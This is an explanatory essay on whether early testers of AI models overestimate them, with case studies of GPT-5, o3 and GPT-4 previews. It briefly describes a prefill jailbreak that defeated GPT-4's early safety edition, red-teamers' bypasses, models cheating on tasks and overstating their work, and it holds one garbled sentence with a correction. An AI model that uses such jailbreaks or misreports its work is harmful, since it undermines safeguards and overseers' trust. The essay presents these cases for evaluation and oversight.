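# Do people with early access to AI models overestimate them?

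## Who sees a model before release, and what overestimating it would mean

AI companies let some people use a new model before the public can. Their own staff work with it, outside specialists test it for dangerous abilities, and selected customers try it on their own problems. Much of what everyone else first learns about a model comes from this small group, often on the day of release, when hardly anyone else can check it. These early users may overestimate how much the model will matter, but they may also know more about it than everyone else.

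Early access means using a model before its public release, or using one that the company never releases. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions two other models that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has no plans to release publicly. (A system card is a developer's report of a model's test results and safety findings.) Fable and Mythos are the same model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards, while only vetted people and organizations can use Mythos, which has fewer.

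### Kinds of early access

Employees normally get a model first and have it longest. Anthropic's researchers and engineers used Mythos 5.1 extensively in their daily work before its release in September 2026. Employees don't all get access at once, though. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that the model had to pass, followed by a period of restricted use, before staff more widely could use it as a coding agent. The length of the employees' head start is mostly guesswork. *Model access for third-parties*, a mid-2026 essay on the gap between company staff and outside safety researchers, guesses that public models will trail the best internal ones by three to six months. It adds that staff probably work with fewer safeguards, face looser limits on cost and volume, and can train the model further for their own tasks. Employees do not see how the model works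 for an ordinary customer, who has the public safeguards on and has to pay for usage.

Red-teamers are people whom a developer engages to provoke harmful behavior. OpenAI began recruiting them for GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before release. For GPT-4o, they started work in early March 2024, about ten weeks before launch, and tested snapshots from different stages of training, some with less mature safety measures than others. These dates come from OpenAI's system cards, as collected in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. They limit how long the red-teaming as a whole could have lasted, but they don't show how long any one person used the model. Anthropic put Fable 5 through more than 1,000 hours of outside red-teaming, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. That total doesn't show individual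 time either, since it could mean five people working for five weeks or a hundred people working for ten hours each.

Outside evaluators are organizations that test models they did not build. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures how much work AI systems can do by themselves, received the final version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version with safeguards removed. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering (METR, 2026). Outside evaluators usually get less access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that they can often only send a model questions and read its answers. Companies withhold the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the activity inside the model, and they share limited technical information,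 much of which the evaluators cannot verify.

Testing time is also short. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and most published testing periods are shorter. The table's rows up to February 2026 use figures that *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines* collected from system cards and METR's reports. The figure for Mythos 5.1 comes from Anthropic's system card, and the one for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, an organization that tests models for biological risks.

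| Model and release | Tester | Access before release |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days of testing |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier version |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | First version 4 weeks ahead; 3 weeks of testing |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | From 7 days ahead |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
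| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio | First version 22 days ahead; final report 4 days ahead |

For many other models, nobody published how long testers had access, so these rows may not be typical. Testers with a week of access may also get less than a week of useful work done. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, got its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch. According to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, it declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop.

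Government testers work on similar terms, and their access can be deeper. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used to receive Anthropic's systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information. But companies give pre-release access voluntarily and can stop (Apollo Research, 2026). Anthropic left AISI out of the testing of Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so for one of its models, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra, but gave it too little time to finish testing how easily people could monitor the model when it works as an agent.

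Launch partners are customers who get a model days to months before the public and try it on their own work. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited number of organizations and promised it to paying ChatGPT users in the following days. Anthropic sent a preview of Mythos to about 150 organizations from April 2026, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026), and the public got Fable 5 only in June. Anthropic delayed the public release because the model was good at finding security flaws, and South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) names the US government among the early users. Partners run their own tests, but the developer chooses which of their remarks to publish, as Anthropic did on its launch page for Fable 5, so readers of the page don't learn what the other customers thought.

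Invited reviewers are the least documented group. They are journalists, bloggers and programmers with large audiences, such as those OpenAI brought to a preview event for GPT-5. Companies seldom publish the terms of this access, so outsiders usually cannot tell how long a reviewer had the model or whether it was the version later released.

### Capability, impact and timing

Overestimating a model can mean at least three things. A person may overestimate its capability, which is what it can do when tested on a task. They may judge its capability correctly but overestimate its impact, which is how much the model changes work, markets or security. They may also be right about both but expect the impact years too early. Impact takes time because firms must first buy the model, trust it and reorganize their work around it.

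METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic printed in its system card, shows how large the gap can be between measuring a model's capability and predicting its effect on research. METR ran the model on a small number of tasks and found it generally better than public models. It did especially well in a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget, but was below expert level in open-ended research and in judging conceptual arguments. From these findings about capability, METR inferred that the model would noticeably speed up researchers but probably could not run research projects of several weeks by itself. That inference also depends on METR's premise that real research gives sparser and more expensive feedback than test tasks do.

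In an April 2026 survey cited in the same document, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. The company estimated that its overall progress had sped up by a factor of less than two. Both figures could be right, since a programmer who writes code four times as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish. METR suspected that the fourfold figure was too high, though it had not set out to check Anthropic's method. Even if that figure were accurate, it would be a poor guide to how much faster the company progresses, and a worse one to the model's effect on an insurance firm in its first year of using it.

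### Proximity bias, and why it differs from inaccuracy

Take a question with a numerical answer, such as the share of software companies that will use a certain model a year after its release. The signed error of a forecast is the forecast minus the outcome, so a positive number means overestimation. Proximity bias is then the mean signed error of people with early access minus the mean signed error of comparable people without it, on the same question at the same date:

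*proximity bias = mean(early-access forecast − outcome) − mean(outsider forecast − outcome)*

Comparable outsiders have to match insiders at least in profession, forecasting skill and prior enthusiasm for AI. Otherwise, any measured difference will mostly reflect who takes a job at an AI company. The date matters because information leaks, so an outsider in June may know what only staff knew in March.

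"Proximity bias" has an older, unrelated meaning in management, where it refers to favoring employees who work nearby over those who work from home (Hirsch, 2022, *Preventing Proximity Bias in a Hybrid Workplace*; UC Davis, *What is proximity bias?*).

Both groups forecast the same outcome, so it cancels out of the definition of proximity bias, leaving the average early-access forecast minus the average outsider forecast. Proximity bias can therefore be computed before the outcome is known, but it doesn't show which group is wrong. Suppose 40% of software companies end up using the model, and the average forecast was 40% among people with early access and 30% among outsiders. Proximity bias is then plus 10 points, even though the average early-access forecast was exactly right. Showing that people with early access overestimated the model also requires their own mean signed error, which can't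 be computed until the outcome is known.

A group can also be biased and still be the better one to ask. Statisticians often score forecasts by mean squared error, which splits into two parts:

*mean squared error = bias² + variance*

Here bias is a group's mean signed error, and variance is the square of the spread (standard deviation) of individual forecasts around the group's average. As an invented example, suppose insiders average 10 points too high with a spread of 5, while outsiders average exactly right with a spread of 15. The mean squared error, which is bias squared plus variance, is 100 + 25 = 125 for insiders and 0 + 225 = 225 for outsiders. A reader who can consult only one person would do better on average with an insider, unless the insiders' bias exceeds about 14 points. If the reader also knows from earlier releases that insiders run 10 points high, subtracting 10 from an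 insider's forecast reduces the error to 25.

Such a correction is only as reliable as the record it is based on. If insiders are only 3 points too high on the next model, their uncorrected forecasts have an error of 34, and subtracting the usual 10 points raises it to 74.

Averaging a group's estimates reduces their scatter but not a bias that everyone in the group shares. In this example, with two independent people on each side, both groups' averages have an expected error of 112.5. With nine on each side, the expected error is 25 for the outsiders' average and about 103 for the insiders'. So even when one person who has used the model is more reliable than one outsider, a group of outsiders can be more accurate than a group of insiders. How far this applies to real outsiders depends on whether they are independent, and many of them read the same news and launch-day posts.

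### Does closeness inflate judgment or inform it?

One view is that people with early access overestimate a model because they see its best results first, many of them have money or reputation tied up in it, and the material they pass on favors success. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with achievements from prerelease testing, including results on two open problems in the physics of black holes and a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. These achievements are real, but someone chose them, and they don't show how often the model failed at comparable tasks.

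Charnock and colleagues argue, by contrast, that evaluators with fuller access and more time miss fewer dangerous abilities and also overstate fewer, because they can rerun tests and see results in context. Some people with early access have given modest assessments. Anthropic's staff found that Mythos 5.1 often stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was and failed to verify important claims. The company concluded that the model was nowhere near replacing senior researchers, and gave its own daily use of the model as the main reason. After almost three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio reported mixed changes in biological ability and no distinct step up. Insiders may also see progress earlier than others do, by about 2.5 months according to one estimate.

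It is also possible that closeness does each of these things for different questions, and this seems to me-free reasoning the most natural expectation.

[Correction: the sentence just above is garbled. It should read: "It is also possible that closeness does each of these things for different questions, and this is the most natural expectation."]

Using a model teaches a person a lot about what it can do but very little about how fast hospitals or banks will adopt it. Early access should therefore improve forecasts of a model's capabilities, but it might not improve forecasts of its impact, and might make them worse if people carry their confidence about capabilities over to impact.

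An experiment could distinguish between these views. A company would give the model to a random half of a pool of similar people, then have everyone record forecasts on the same day about capability, impact and timing, with rules fixed in advance for settling each question. If access makes people overestimate the model, the half with access will forecast higher and end up further above the outcomes. If access makes people better informed, their forecasts will be closer to the outcomes, whether higher or lower than the other half's. If the effect is mixed, the pattern will differ by type of question. An easier test would be to ask staff at several companies about their own and their rivals' models, since people who overrate only their employer's product are probably showing loyalty or self-interest.

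Clean comparisons of this kind are rare because companies choose who gets access, and confidentiality agreements limit what those people may publish. Outsiders often don't know the model exists, so they can't answer the same question on the same date. The public may also get something different from what the testers used. In one security benchmark, Fable 5.1's safeguards redirected roughly half of its coding runs to an older model, although eWeek reports that Anthropic puts the figure for Fable 5 in ordinary use at under 5% of sessions.

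Testers can also change the outcome. SecureBio found that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its outer filters off, rarely refused requests to help evade biological screening. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused every such request. Anyone who had predicted trouble based on the early variant would then look alarmist, partly because the warning had led to a fix.

Even the outcome can be hard to measure. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours if attempts where the model cheated counted as failures, 71 hours if they were excluded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these estimates robust. A forecast of 40 hours would have been far too high by the first estimate and too low by the other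 two.

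## How testers are chosen, what they are shown and what they may say

A company releasing a new model decides whom to invite to test it early, which version they use and when they may publish. The people it invites decide whether to accept the terms, what to try, and whether the results deserve a post or a video. Any of these decisions can make the published verdicts more favorable, even if every tester is honest.

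### Invitations, terms and rewards

Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, later described OpenAI's preview of GPT-5, which he attended at the company's headquarters a couple of weeks before the release on August 7, 2025. OpenAI had invited four other developers: Claire Vo, who hosts a podcast about using AI at work; Theo Browne, a YouTuber who covers programming; Ben Hylak, co-founder of Raindrop, which sells tools for monitoring AI products; and Shawn Wang, known as swyx, of the newsletter Latent Space. OpenAI paid the guests for a couple of hours of their time, and a professional crew filmed them as they tried the model. Willison had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and a waiver for the video.

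All five build software. They were a sensible group to ask about a model whose strong point was coding, but none of them was there to represent people who use ChatGPT for company or for help with an essay. The terms also narrow the group, because a developer who refuses to be filmed or to keep quiet about the model can't take part. The public seldom hears from those who decline.

Safety testers are selected differently, though familiarity with the company still counts. For GPT-5, OpenAI hired 19 red-teamers with doctorates in biology, half with substantial experience attacking its earlier models, according to the system card passages that the blogger Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. Their job was to find danger, so any bias would probably lead them to overrate the model's ability to do harm. They reported 46 possible ways around its safeguards. OpenAI judged that only three of these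 reports contained information practically useful for making biological weapons, though it had an interest in a low count. Across all its red-teaming of GPT-5, more than 400 outside testers spent over 9,000 hours, or roughly three working days each.

OpenAI asked for no control over what Willison wrote after the preview, except for an embargo, which barred him from publishing before a set date. An embargo leaves reviewers free to be critical, but it also makes the early verdicts all come out at launch, when ordinary users have nothing to compare them with. Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who also had early access to GPT-5, wrote One Useful Thing's *GPT-5 it just does stuff* before OpenAI had published any official test results. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* calls launch day the worst day to review a model, because reviewers don't yet know enough about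 it.

Companies can restrict employees far more tightly. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI's exit agreement barred former employees from ever criticizing the company (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign could lose vested shares, probably worth millions of dollars. OpenAI dropped these terms after the report. Until then, the lack of public criticism from former staff was very weak evidence that they had no complaints.

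For reviewers, direct payment is often the smallest reward. Willison lists the GPT-5 session as the only time a company that makes language models has paid him. More often he receives free usage credits and invitations to events. He has also disclosed a flight, hotel and some dinners for a preview at Microsoft's offices, and a preview computer from Nvidia. An audience is probably worth more than any of these. A reviewer with early access can publish something on launch day that almost nobody else can, and needs another invitation to do it again. Willison gets previews from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, so he doesn't depend on any one of them. Mollick takes no money from AI companies and doesn't show them his posts in advance, but he too signs non-disclosure agreements to get access.

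Some testers also have products that depend on the model. In *An exclusive inside look at GPT-5*, Vo tried GPT-5 in ChatPRD, her own software for writing product plans, which also sponsored the episode. Hylak's company began offering some customers an agent built on GPT-5 on the morning he published his review. Launch partners, such as the organizations that received Mythos Preview, can get a head start on their competitors. Employees often own shares in their company, and people who expect AI to matter a lot are more likely to work on it.

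### What OpenAI and its testers said about GPT-5

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been talking up GPT-5 for months, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Met With Mixed Reviews, Confusion in First Day* (2025). Shortly before the launch he posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying weapon from *Star Wars*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) called the model "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models". According to Windows Central's *Sam Altman Touted GPT-5 as Revolutionary*, the company also likened it to a team of PhD-level experts. In launch-day posts that Mowshowitz collected, Altman promised businesses a "step-change", and an OpenAI employee called GPT-5 "way better" at software engineering than Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's best model at the time.

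The invited developers were more specific, and most of them were more cautious. In *GPT-5*, Willison (2025) wrote after two weeks of daily use that the model was his new favorite but not a dramatic leap ahead of others. He had never wanted to rerun a prompt on a different model. He reported that it sorted a price table wrongly, among other failures, and he was unimpressed by its defenses against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. He also wrote that he hadn't seen a single hallucination, meaning a confident false statement about the world. After readers objected, he agreed that this was partly because he had learned to avoid the prompts that cause hallucinations, so a less practiced user would have seen more of them.

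Hylak was the most enthusiastic in print. In Latent Space's *GPT-5 Hands-On*, he called GPT-5 "the closest to AGI we've ever been" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can). His best evidence was that GPT-5 fixed, in one attempt, conflicts between software packages that two rival setups, using OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, had failed to resolve. But he found it worse at writing than GPT-4.5 and perhaps even GPT-4o. He guessed that AI had gone from about 65% to about 72% of the way to automating software engineering. He gave no method for either number, and a seven-point gain is much less dramatic than his talk of AGI. Wang added that during the filming GPT-5 had updated an old program to run GPT-5, which for him was a moment to "feel the AGI".

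Vo compared GPT-5 with GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, and found it better at code and technical documents but liable to skip questions about the business. That comparison couldn't show how GPT-5 compared with other companies' models. Browne loved GPT-5, and of the five he had the most trouble afterwards.

Mollick, who was not in the filmed group, called GPT-5 "a big deal" and described a serious flaw in the same post. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 was a collection of models with a router, a program that chose which model answered each question. When Mollick asked for a difficult drawing in code, the router classified the task as easy about two-thirds of the time, and the resulting picture was much worse. He noticed this problem before release, and it became one of the main complaints afterward.

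### What users got

Users began complaining almost immediately after OpenAI moved them to GPT-5 without warning and removed ChatGPT's older models, including GPT-4o. Some lost a way of working they relied on, while others felt they had lost a companion. A Reddit post calling the change a bait-and-switch drew 10,000 upvotes. The router also broke down for much of launch day, and Altman admitted in a note reproduced by Willison (2025) that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users and began to show which model had answered each question. It also raised the weekly limit on reasoning messages on the $20 plan from 200 to 3,000. Altman called the sudden removal of the old models a mistake.

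Viewers accused Browne of being a shill, and he responded with a second video. Birchtree's *Don't learn the wrong lesson* reports Browne's explanation that the GPT-5 people were now using was not the one he had tested. Birchtree's author thinks Browne was sincere but that taking part in the launch had swayed him, much as recording a podcast in a special room at a conference had made the author himself more excited.

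Browne could be right even if OpenAI hadn't changed the model itself, because the name "GPT-5" covered many configurations. Developers could choose from three sizes and four reasoning levels, giving twelve combinations. Mollick, quoted by Willison, pointed out that GPT-5 topped the ranking by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, at its highest reasoning level but ranked below GPT-4.1 at its lowest. Hylak also said after the launch that GPT-5 in ChatGPT was not the same as the GPT-5 that developers connect to their own software, and that ChatGPT was "really bad right now".

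According to figures from Altman that Mowshowitz reprints, the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from under 1% to 7% after GPT-5's launch. Among subscribers to the $20 plan, it rose from 7% to 24%. So on a typical day, more than nine in ten free users didn't get the kind of answer that had impressed Mollick, who trusted the weaker GPT-5 models much less. Many of these users may have asked easy questions that needed no reasoning, but a review of GPT-5 at its best was still a poor guide to what most people would see.

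To test Browne's explanation properly, someone would have to take prompts and answers saved from the preview and rerun the prompts on the released model at the same settings. Testers could do this routinely if their agreements allowed them to keep and publish the results.

### A botched launch or an overrated model

The rollout explains much of the first day's disappointment, but not all of it, because some of the unhappy users never touched ChatGPT's router. In *GPT 5 is really bad (at least in Cursor)*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, programmers complained that the model was slow and followed instructions poorly. Hylak answered that developers had simply swapped GPT-5 into products designed for Claude, and that it needed more adaptation. He may have been right, since OpenAI said within days that it had doubled GPT-5's speed in Cursor, but one could excuse almost any bad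 result this way.

Others thought the model was good and the expectations were wrong. In *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025), William Falcon, who runs the AI company Lightning AI, said that each earlier generation had been a massive jump and that GPT-5 was not noticeably better than GPT-4. That is too harsh if he meant GPT-4 as released in 2023, because OpenAI had already released much of the improvement since then in models such as o3. Evans (2025), a technology analyst, saw the same steady progress as in the previous two or three years, and blamed the backlash on the model's name and on executives' loose talk of superintelligence.

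By mid-August, careful reviewers had reached much the same view as Willison. After a week of testing, the newsletter Understanding AI described GPT-5 as the most capable model its author had used, but not the breakthrough people had expected. Mowshowitz thought it a good but not great set of models, with the reasoning versions a substantial upgrade on o3. By their standard, early access did not inflate Willison's judgment. Hylak's praise went further, but nobody can check "closest to AGI" against an outcome. The clearest overestimates came from OpenAI. It claimed that GPT-5 was far better than Opus 4.1 at software engineering, but Mowshowitz compared this claim with users' preferences and concluded that it didn't hold up.

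OpenAI also misjudged how people would receive the model, which is separate from how capable it was. Altman admitted that the company had underestimated how much people cared about certain qualities of GPT-4o. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, and five software developers, or even fifty, could hardly have warned OpenAI that some of those users would grieve for GPT-4o. Developers did try the new model in large numbers, since OpenAI's traffic from outside software roughly doubled in a day.

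### The two versions of o3

OpenAI's o3, the reasoning model that preceded GPT-5, had different test scores in preview than at release. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. The ARC Prize foundation tested the preview itself on its visual puzzles, called ARC-AGI. OpenAI reported the preview's score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI assembled. ARC Prize and Epoch AI then tested the released model.

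| Test | Preview, December 2024 | Released model, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing | 41% at low reasoning, 53% at medium |
| FrontierMath | About 25% | About 10% |

A forecast of the released o3's ARC-AGI score at its medium setting would have been about 23 points too high if based on the preview's lower score, and over 34 points too high if based on its higher score. The preview made six attempts at each puzzle for the lower score and 1,024 for the higher one, which no ordinary customer would pay for. According to ARC Prize, OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for use in products, and that every released version used less computing than the preview tested in December. OpenAI had also trained the preview, but not the released model, on some of the public ARC-AGI puzzles.

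The FrontierMath scores are harder to compare because OpenAI and Epoch AI used different sets of problems. Epoch AI also suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or better supporting software. OpenAI's December results included a lower score close to the one Epoch AI later found, but people remembered the 25%.

ARC Prize correctly judged the model it was given. François Chollet, who created the test, called the result an important jump in ability, but wrote that o3 was not AGI and might score under 30% on the next version of the puzzles. The released o3 scored about 3% on that version. In December 2025 ARC Prize reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% on the original puzzles at about $12 per puzzle, compared with an estimated $4,500 for the o3 preview. The December 2024 scores overstated the ability of the model customers got four months later, but were about right for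 what they could buy after a year.

### What happens with other products

Economists have measured similar effects in ordinary product reviews, though nobody has run a comparable study on AI previews. *Self-Selection and Information Role of Online Product Reviews* (Li and Hitt, 2008) found that Amazon book ratings tended to start high and decline. Li and Hitt argued that the first buyers are the people most likely to enjoy a book, such as the author's existing fans, and that later buyers have different tastes. They also pointed out that a firm could exploit this by encouraging the customers most likely to be pleased to buy first. A company running an invited preview can go further and choose the first users itself.

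The decline has other possible causes. *Sequential and Temporal Dynamics of Online Opinion* (Godes and Silva, 2012) found the same downward trend in book ratings. The trend reversed after accounting for the calendar date of each review, because ratings across the site had also been changing. Ratings still fell with each additional review, which the paper linked to later buyers finding it harder to tell from many mixed reviews whether a book would suit them. Early enthusiasm for a product is therefore weak evidence that its first users were unrepresentative.

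Gifts also affect reviews. In 2016, the review-analysis site ReviewMeta compared millions of Amazon reviews and found that reviewers who disclosed receiving a product free or at a discount gave it 4.74 stars out of 5 on average, while other reviewers gave 4.36. Part of that gap may come from which products sellers give away. Cabral and Li (2015) avoided this problem in *A Dollar for Your Thoughts* by selling items on eBay themselves and offering some buyers a small rebate for leaving feedback of any kind. When delivery was slow, buyers who had been offered the rebate were less likely to leave negative feedback. They would have received the money for a complaint too, so they were most likely returning a favor.

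These findings apply to an embargoed preview with no editorial control, since OpenAI could make praise more likely without asking for it. The size of the effect may differ, though, because an eBay buyer has no reputation to protect, while Willison and Mollick would lose readers if their reviews kept proving wrong.

### How much an enthusiastic report should count

A made-up example shows how selection weakens the evidence. Suppose that one new model in five is a major advance. If a model is a major advance, an invited tester publishes an enthusiastic report 95% of the time. If it isn't, the tester still does so 70% of the time, because the company has chosen someone who tends to like new models. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the model is a major advance once one enthusiastic report has appeared:

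*(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.70) = 0.19 / 0.75 ≈ 25%*

The report raises the probability only from 20% to about 25%, because an enthusiastic report is only 1.36 times as likely for a major advance as for an ordinary model (0.95 divided by 0.70). Five independent enthusiastic reports would multiply the odds by 1.36 five times, turning odds of 1 to 4 into about 1.15 to 1, a probability of just over 53%.

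But testers whom a company picks in the same way are not independent. They have similar jobs, try similar tasks on the same version, and may talk to each other. If all five always reacted alike, the last four reports would add nothing and the probability would stay at 25%. If they react alike 80% of the time and independently otherwise, five enthusiastic reports raise the probability to about 28%, so the last four together add less than the first did.

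A lukewarm report from the same pool is much more informative. In this example, one appears 5% of the time when the model is a major advance and 30% of the time when it is ordinary, so a single lukewarm report cuts the probability of a major advance from 20% to 4%. By the same reasoning, the most useful parts of the GPT-5 reviews were the reservations of people who liked the model, such as Willison's comment that it was "not a dramatic departure" and Mollick's that its router was unreliable. Silence could also be informative, but only if readers knew how many people had early access and published nothing.

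Detail can also make praise more informative. Suppose a tester reports that a new model solved a problem that the best existing models had failed to solve, and that such reports appear for half of major advances but only a tenth of ordinary models. One such report would raise the probability that the model is a major advance from 20% to about 56%, more than five independent expressions of enthusiasm would. Hylak's account of the incompatible packages is a report of this kind. Its value depends on how many other hard problems he tried and whether he would have published the failures.

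## How first use shapes a tester's judgment

Even a tester who publishes every failure can overrate a model, because the first tasks people try may be a poor sample of the work they would later give it. Several small errors, each of which can feel like careful testing, can add up to an overestimate even when the tester has accepted no free travel and owns no shares in the company.

### How an honest estimate drifts upward

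Take an invented tester whose job consists half of routine tasks, at which a new model succeeds 90% of the time, and half of open-ended ones, at which it succeeds 30% of the time. Over the whole job, the model succeeds 60% of the time. On the first evening the tester mostly tries routine tasks, which are quick to set up and easy to check. If eight tasks in ten are routine, the expected success rate is 78%. A week later the tester remembers 90% of the successes, which were exciting, but only 60% of the failures, some of which looked like badly worded requests. The success rate in the tester's memory is then:

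*(0.78 × 0.90) / (0.78 × 0.90 + 0.22 × 0.60) ≈ 84%*

The tester's estimate is 24 points too high, even though the tester made nothing up. Someone who remembers irritating failures better than successes would make an estimate that is too low.

Some failures appear only in longer work. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right 95% of the time and never repairs its mistakes. It will almost always succeed at one-step tasks but will finish a 20-step task correctly only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). A tester who spends the first evening on short questions can't see this difference.

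Trying only a few tasks doesn't by itself raise a group's average estimate of a model's reliability. If a model fails 5% of the time, about 60% of testers who try ten tasks will see no failures, but the rest will see a failure rate of at least 10%, so the average across all testers is still right. The reports that reach other people will be misleading if testers who saw no failures are the most likely to share their results.

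Judgments of speed can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a programmer spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, and a model makes that part five times as fast. The programmer saves eight hours, so the whole week's work is only 1.25 times as fast, but the programmer notices the fivefold gain first. An experiment with software developers found a gap between how fast they felt they worked and their measured speed.

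The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished the "inside view", which judges a case from its own details, from the "outside view", which starts from how similar cases turned out. A tester who has just watched a model solve a hard problem naturally takes the inside view. To take the outside view, the tester would ask how often earlier models impressed testers just as much, and what changed as a result of those models.

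### Nathan Labenz's two months with GPT-4

Nathan Labenz has described his early access to GPT-4 in unusual detail. He was research lead at Waymark, which makes video ads with AI, and OpenAI gave him a text-only preview of the model in 2022 because Waymark was a customer. He discussed it two weeks after the model's launch in March 2023, in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*. He added more that November in an account that the podcast 80,000 Hours rebroadcast.

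Labenz received the invitation at midnight and stayed up for hours trying tasks that earlier models had failed. GPT-4 wrote a Waymark script without being shown examples, as well as opening lines of exactly seven words for children's stories. Two days later he told OpenAI that the importance of what it had made "cannot be overstated", and within two weeks he was predicting economic transformation.

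Tasks that old models failed are a good test of progress, but they can only make the new model look better than the old ones because they don't show what it does worse. One tester, for example, later found that GPT-5's writing was weaker.

Labenz then replayed real visits to a doctor, a dentist and an immigration lawyer, with GPT-4 as the professional and himself as the client. He chose these because he could check GPT-4's answers against what the professionals had told him. When he described an odd lump of white material on the back of a tooth, GPT-4 listed possible explanations and recommended nearly the same treatment as his real dentist had. He insisted that he hadn't cherry-picked these successes and that most took no special effort. The test was still easier than a real appointment, because a patient who already knows the diagnosis has a good idea of which details to mention.

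The failures came when Labenz gave GPT-4 longer jobs. With its help, he wrote a program that let it run code, search the web and hand parts of a task to copies of itself. He asked it whether Queen Elizabeth II, who had just died, was still alive. GPT-4 divided the job sensibly and found the right web pages, but it sometimes searched for an exact headline such as "Queen Elizabeth dies". When it didn't find those words, it concluded that she was alive. When he asked it to check its work, it approved the wrong answer, and he never fixed this problem.

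Labenz was also quick to dismiss negative reports. When another red-teamer reported "No improvement over GPT-3", he was sure the person was using the model wrongly. He had some grounds, since results in 2022 depended heavily on how people worded their requests, and few other testers seemed to know the techniques. He tried to post versions that worked better. But a tester who credits the model for its successes and blames users for its failures will overestimate it, unless somebody checks that better wording fixes the failures. Benchmarks would have helped by giving a success rate over a fixed set of tasks, but OpenAI told its testers not to run them. Labenz partly got around the ban by trying individual benchmark questions by hand.

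OpenAI's staff came closer to taking the outside view. They asked Labenz whether the model might be useful for knowledge work, when he already preferred it to going to the doctor. He told them they were underrating it, and they replied that people had found less use than expected for earlier models they had thought were a big deal. He asked whether the company had coached them to play the model down, and they denied it. But OpenAI let them say so little that their private opinions may have been different.

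### Which of these judgments held up

Labenz's view of GPT-4's capability held up well. He concluded that it was better than the average person at most tasks and close to expert level at routine professional ones, but that it couldn't produce new science. In November 2023 he said that later research had supported this view. He cited a Harvard Medical School study in which a version of GPT-4 that could read images beat human respondents on 934 diagnostic cases, though it also missed some obvious diagnoses. Labenz isn't a neutral judge of his own record, but his view included limits that later tests could have disproved.

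Nobody can score Labenz's prediction of economic transformation, because he gave no date or size. Caution led at least some of OpenAI's staff to expect too little. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 with GPT-3.5, a weaker model than the one Labenz had tested. According to Labenz, it attracted more users in its first days than anyone in the company's internal guessing pool had predicted.

Two months of testing taught Labenz more about the model's abilities than about what OpenAI would do next, and his clearest mistake was being too pessimistic about its safety work. During the preview, OpenAI gave the testers a "Safety" edition that was supposed to refuse harmful requests. Labenz defeated it within minutes by writing the first few words of the model's answer himself. He began to doubt that OpenAI had any safety methods that worked, and took his concerns to a member of its board. ChatGPT's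 safeguards turned out to be much stronger than those he had tested, and he accepted that the work he had seen was early and unfinished. He wasn't entirely wrong, since one of his prompts, for tricking a person into revealing private information, still worked on GPT-4 for months after release.

### Microsoft's "Sparks" paper and Altman's warning

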